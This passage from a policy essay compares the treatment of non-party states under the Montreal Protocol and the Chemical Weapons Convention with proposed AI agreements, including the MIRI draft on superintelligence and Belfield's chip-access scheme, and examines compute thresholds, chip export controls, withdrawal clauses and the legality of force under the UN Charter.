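The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. Its article 4 restricts purchases as well as sales. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Parties later banned imports of products that contained CFCs. They also considered banning products made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, but decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible.

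Article 4 has an exception that the chemical convention lacks. The parties may trade with a non-party as if it had joined, provided they find that it fully complies with the protocol's limits, has supplied data to show it, and applies the trade restrictions to other outsiders.

### Did the rules bring states in?

American ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention is good evidence that trade restrictions on non-members can persuade states to join a treaty. The US Senate approved the convention only five days before it took effect. The American chemical industry had lobbied for approval, warning that staying out could cost it up to $600 million a year in exports. The estimate came from an interested party, but it gave senators a commercial reason to support a disarmament treaty.

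The Chemical Weapons Convention now has 193 parties. Of the four UN members still outside, Egypt refuses to join as long as Israel stays out of the NPT, and Israel has signed but never ratified. Both governments evidently care more about their security than about losing some suppliers of chemicals. Syria joined in 2013 because the United States was threatening air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, not because of lost suppliers. OPCW investigators later attributed further chemical attacks to the Syrian air force.

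Every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, is a common example of a state that joined to protect its trade. Taiwan can't join UN treaties, but it followed the protocol's limits, largely to protect its exports. In 1990 the parties created a fund of $160 million to help poorer countries switch to other chemicals, and agreed to add $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, but it is hard to tell whether they joined for the money or because of the trade rules.

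Most of the world's large producers had joined each treaty before its restrictions took full effect. If only a few small importers had joined, the trade ban would have hurt those importers more than the states outside the treaty.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most detailed proposal for an AI agreement goes much further than either treaty. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, published a complete draft text with a commentary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues want to postpone it, possibly for decades, but accept that governments don't yet have the political will.

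The draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, slightly less computation than developers used to train several strong models of 2025. Runs above 10^22 operations would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Five of the draft's articles matter most for a state that stays outside the agreement.

| Article | What the parties promise | Consequence for a non-party |
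|---|---|---|
| I | To assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against superintelligence projects outside the agreement | Its friends inside the agreement may not obstruct such measures |
| V | To keep every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility, and to give 14 days' notice of transfers | It can't quietly obtain chips from a party |
| VI | To sell AI chips and chip-making equipment only with approval | The answer is normally no |
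| VII | To accept continuous monitoring of how their chips are used | It can't qualify for chips simply by offering to accept the same monitoring |
| XII | To tolerate "protective actions" against anyone developing superintelligence, as a last resort | It may be the target |

Most of the treaties discussed so far forbid parties to help an outsider do what the parties themselves have renounced. Article I also commits its parties to help stop the outsider, or at least not to obstruct the effort. Scher and colleagues argue that a ban on assistance isn't enough if one superintelligence anywhere would be a catastrophe.

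The draft also has an ordinary clause against assisting forbidden research. Article VIII defines assistance to include funding, hosting, teaching and publishing, so a party couldn't defend an upload to a public website by saying it had no particular recipient. The clause would also cover a company in one state that hires an engineer in a second state to operate chips in a third.

Article VI would also require parties to get authorisation before selling a non-party any chip other than AI hardware that is made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. This includes the main processors in most phones and laptops. The draft doesn't presume refusal for these chips, but the coalition's technical body would have to authorise and track a very large trade.

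Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but Scher and colleagues don't expect it to join as an ordinary party. Under the wording of article VI, it would then be an outsider, and a Dutch company would normally have to refuse to sell it chip-making machines. They suggest copying the NPT, under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. But the draft would need to add an exception like the one in the Montreal Protocol, because article I reserves these chips and factories for parties.

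### Remote use and the 39-day calculation

A non-party that can't buy chips might still rent them. Scher and colleagues note that article VI doesn't prevent this, though inspectors would monitor the chips to make sure nobody used them for a forbidden run. If allowing rentals proved too risky, the parties could ban outsiders from renting chips or even from using finished models online.

The present American rule on rented computing power is much looser. A simple calculation, which doesn't come from the draft, shows how far a customer could get with 757 H100s, the most that fit under the rule's threshold:

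1. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.
2. At 40% of that speed, 757 of them perform 757 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second.
3. Dividing 10^24 by 3.0 × 10^17 gives about 3.3 million seconds, or 39 days.

A customer that stays just below the American threshold could reach the draft's ceiling in less than six weeks. On the faster assumptions that Scher and colleagues use elsewhere (8-bit numbers and 50% of maximum speed), it would take about 15 days. On its first day, the run would pass the level that requires approval.

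Suppose the data centre is in Malaysia, which has joined the agreement, and the customer's own government hasn't joined. If the run passes 10^24 operations, Malaysia has breached article IV, which obliges each party to prevent such runs within its jurisdiction. The customer's government has breached nothing, because it isn't a party. Malaysia would be in breach even if every chip had arrived in accordance with American law.

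The customer could also stop training just below the ceiling and take the weights home. The draft restricts chips, training and research, but no article restricts the transfer of weights from a permitted run. Training the seven-billion-weight model that an army could turn into targeting software takes only about 6 × 10^23 operations, which would need approval but is under the ceiling. Retraining it on pictures of people with rifles would need no approval. The draft's limits on training wouldn't stop Nerland from building its attack drones. Its restrictions on chips might do so unintentionally, because its definition of AI chips is broad enough to include the small processors that drones carry.

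### Chips for states that meet a standard

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a milder form of exclusion through a Secure Chips Agreement. Participating states would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that join a new international AI agency and comply with its safeguards. A state that failed to comply could correct its behaviour and buy chips again. Belfield thinks states outside the agreement couldn't get around it by stockpiling chips, because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive.

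The agreement would need only a few members at first. Belfield says the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the supply chain, and estimates that the agreement would cover less than 1% of all high-end chips. Companies would give each chip a unique ID and record every sale. Later chips might need regular electronic permits to keep running, so smuggled ones would stop working.

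Belfield suggests that manufacturers could limit how fast a chip exchanges data with its neighbours, so that it can run a model but can't easily join thousands of others to train one. Participating states could sell these limited chips to countries that aren't allowed ordinary ones, an arrangement similar to the chemical schedules.

An earlier proposal would have restricted imports as well. In August 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues suggested an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions based on how they regulate civilian AI, much as the UN's aviation agency audits how governments oversee their airlines. Participating states would ban imports whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export AI chips to them. No government has created such an organisation. The import ban would also be hard to enforce, as the ozone negotiators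 found with circuit boards, because customs officers can't tell by inspecting a product whether AI was used to design it.

### Leaving because an outsider has caught up

Denying chips to outsiders may fail. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, supposes that China and all NATO members have accepted a ceiling on training, and that a weaker state outside the agreement then obtains enough chips to train a model at the ceiling. He wants the signatories to be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead of that state.

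Finke bases the notice period on how long the outsider would still need to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than the period in most of the 86 agreements in a study he cites. A signatory that gave notice when construction began would be free of the ceiling at about the time the outsider could start training.

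The draft by Scher and colleagues would require a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that year, the state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment, and it could still face protective actions after it left. A state that left to race an outsider would therefore lack the chips and equipment to do so.

The two proposals differ because they make different assumptions about outsiders. Finke assumes that signatories can't reliably prevent or predict an outsider's progress, and he wouldn't include a withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up. Scher and colleagues expect the parties to find and stop an outsider that could catch up.

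Finke's timing is tight. The four months start when a signatory gives notice, which it can do only after discovering the site. If its satellites find the building halfway through construction, the outsider gets a two-month head start. The clause also gives outsiders considerable influence, because one new data centre could release the United States or China from the ceiling.

### The case for excluding outsiders

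Scher and colleagues offer the most complete argument for exclusion. It has five premises:

1. A superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere.
2. Limits on the parties alone therefore don't protect them.
3. Building a superintelligence takes thousands of specialised chips.
4. The parties can keep those chips from outsiders for long enough to matter.
5. If that fails, the parties may use force.

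Experts disagree about the first premise. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. They argue that even a 10% chance would justify an agreement. Someone who puts the risk far lower might still support export controls but would be unlikely to support air strikes. The premise also doesn't apply to autonomous weapons. Nerland's drones endanger the people Nerland attacks, which is a good reason not to help Nerland, but they don't threaten all humanity.

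The second premise follows from the first if outsiders are close behind. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

A state that never joined an agreement hasn't consented to its ceiling on training and has no duty to observe it. The parties can still refuse to sell that state chips, because they have no general duty to sell to everyone. The World Trade Organization's rules limit export bans among its members but include an exception for security. This reasoning doesn't justify protective actions against a non-party. Article XII allows such action for developing superintelligence "in violation of" the agreement, although a state can't violate an agreement it hasn't joined.

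The third premise is true today but may not stay true. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 operations would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, which sixteen H100s could do in three days. The draft bans research into such methods, but the ban wouldn't bind researchers in states that hadn't joined, and they could publish what they found. Supporters of the draft can reply that progress would slow sharply if American and Chinese laboratories stopped, since they believe a few hundred people do most of the critical work.

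Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors may need to monitor even relatively small data centres, because several small ones can act as one large one. A state outside the agreement would have no duty to let inspectors in.

### Rival chips

The fourth premise depends on outsiders not building their own supply chain, and a ban on sales gives them a strong reason to try. Belfield acknowledges this, along with the incentive to smuggle chips and to find methods that need fewer of them. He replies that American export controls have already created these incentives. He writes that, by most assessments, smuggling has been relatively small and an independent supply chain is years if not decades away.

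An agreement's ability to keep advanced chips from outsiders depends heavily on whether China joins. Scher and colleagues point out that one Dutch company makes all the machines for printing the most advanced chips, and that Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors. But they note that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. In their plan, China, the state best able to build a rival industry, helps run the agreement and lets inspectors into its factories. Belfield thinks an agreement among American allies, without China, is more likely. It would be easier to negotiate, but it would exclude the one state with the money and engineers to defeat the exclusion by building its own advanced chips.

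Nuclear history supports both sides. The NPT didn't stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from building weapons, but fewer states have them than many people feared in the 1960s. That record is tolerable for nuclear weapons, but not for a technology that Scher and colleagues think nobody can be allowed to build even once.

### Force and the UN Charter

The protective actions listed in Article XII include sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware. A party may act on credible evidence if the action is necessary and proportionate, but it must normally try sanctions and other pressure first. It must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has ended. The other parties promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression.

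That promise has no effect on the target or on the UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties. Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids force against any state except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. The draft relies on self-defence under article 51, which refers to a state that suffers an armed attack. Many governments accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent, but a training run isn't an armed attack, and the danger from the finished model may be months or years away. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

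The draft also sets a low threshold for suspicion. It presumes that unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence. At 2025 prices, the 757 H100s in the earlier calculation cost about $24 million. A university in a non-party state that trained a large translation model could therefore be suspected of pursuing superintelligence, and the draft doesn't explain how the university could rebut the presumption.

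The executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China, would review each action afterwards. Its decisions require consensus, so either member could apparently block a finding that its own strike was unjustified.

Scher and colleagues reply that states will act against a mortal threat whatever a treaty permits, as the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 illustrate. They argue that an explicit rule on such action deters reckless projects better than leaving it unmentioned, and makes it possible to set limits on abuse. The second point is sensible. But the strikes on Iran show only that states sometimes act this way, and Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent shows an action is feasible, not that it succeeds.

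The Security Council could provide a lawful alternative by imposing limits on every UN member, as it did in resolution 1540, and authorising force to enforce them. The United States and China would need seven more votes on the Council and no veto from Russia, Britain or France. The draft lists an appeal to the Council as one of several steps to try before military action. Requiring the Council's approval for such action would remove most of the legal objection, but it would also give those three governments a veto during an emergency.

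### Unequal status

Belfield expects critics to complain, as they do about the NPT, that his agreement would divide the world into states that are allowed to have a powerful technology and states that aren't. He mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip buyers that might resent the conditions. He answers that the division needn't be permanent, since any state can qualify by regulating its own developers. He adds that for China this would be an improvement on export controls that offer it no way to qualify.

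The draft by Scher and colleagues is fairer than the NPT in that its ceiling also applies to the United States and China, but its decision-making is less fair. The executive council can amend the agreement by consensus of its own members, so Brazil could join on one set of terms and later be bound by terms it had no vote on. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as reflecting which states hold power, and argue that a small council can act quickly. They expect almost every other state to join once the United States and China lead, attracted by security and access to chips or pushed by sanctions.

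That may be right about small states, but a government with a serious AI industry would weigh the terms of joining against its prospects outside the agreement. The more easily the council can change the rules, the less the promise of chips is worth to that government.

### A trade rule for the example treaty

The example treaty bans one kind of weapon, so its parties couldn't justify cutting Nerland off from all advanced chips. They could instead borrow the idea of schedules, with different rules for each list of items. The first list would cover complete systems, which the treaty already forbids parties to transfer to anyone. A second might contain model weights that a developer has trained or tested for such a weapon, and labelled footage of people for training such models. Parties could share these with each other for lawful uses but would stop supplying them to non-parties after three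 years. A third would cover general-purpose models and rented processors for military customers. A non-party could still get these if its government certified that an officer approves every strike.

The Montreal Protocol's exception for states that comply without joining would also be worth copying. Nerland may not want to sign because its parliament dislikes treaties in general, or because its government doesn't want to admit that it has changed its mind. If it kept human approval on all its attack drones and let inspectors check, the parties could still treat it as one of them.

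None of this would persuade Nerland if it values unapproved strikes more than what it would lose. How much it would lose depends on who has joined. If Pelland and a few small states are the only parties, Nerland can buy elsewhere, and Pelland has mainly damaged its own alliance. If most of the good suppliers have joined, the three-year deadline starts to matter. So does the temptation to exempt a valued partner, as the nuclear suppliers did for India, and Pelland would probably be the first to ask for an exemption.
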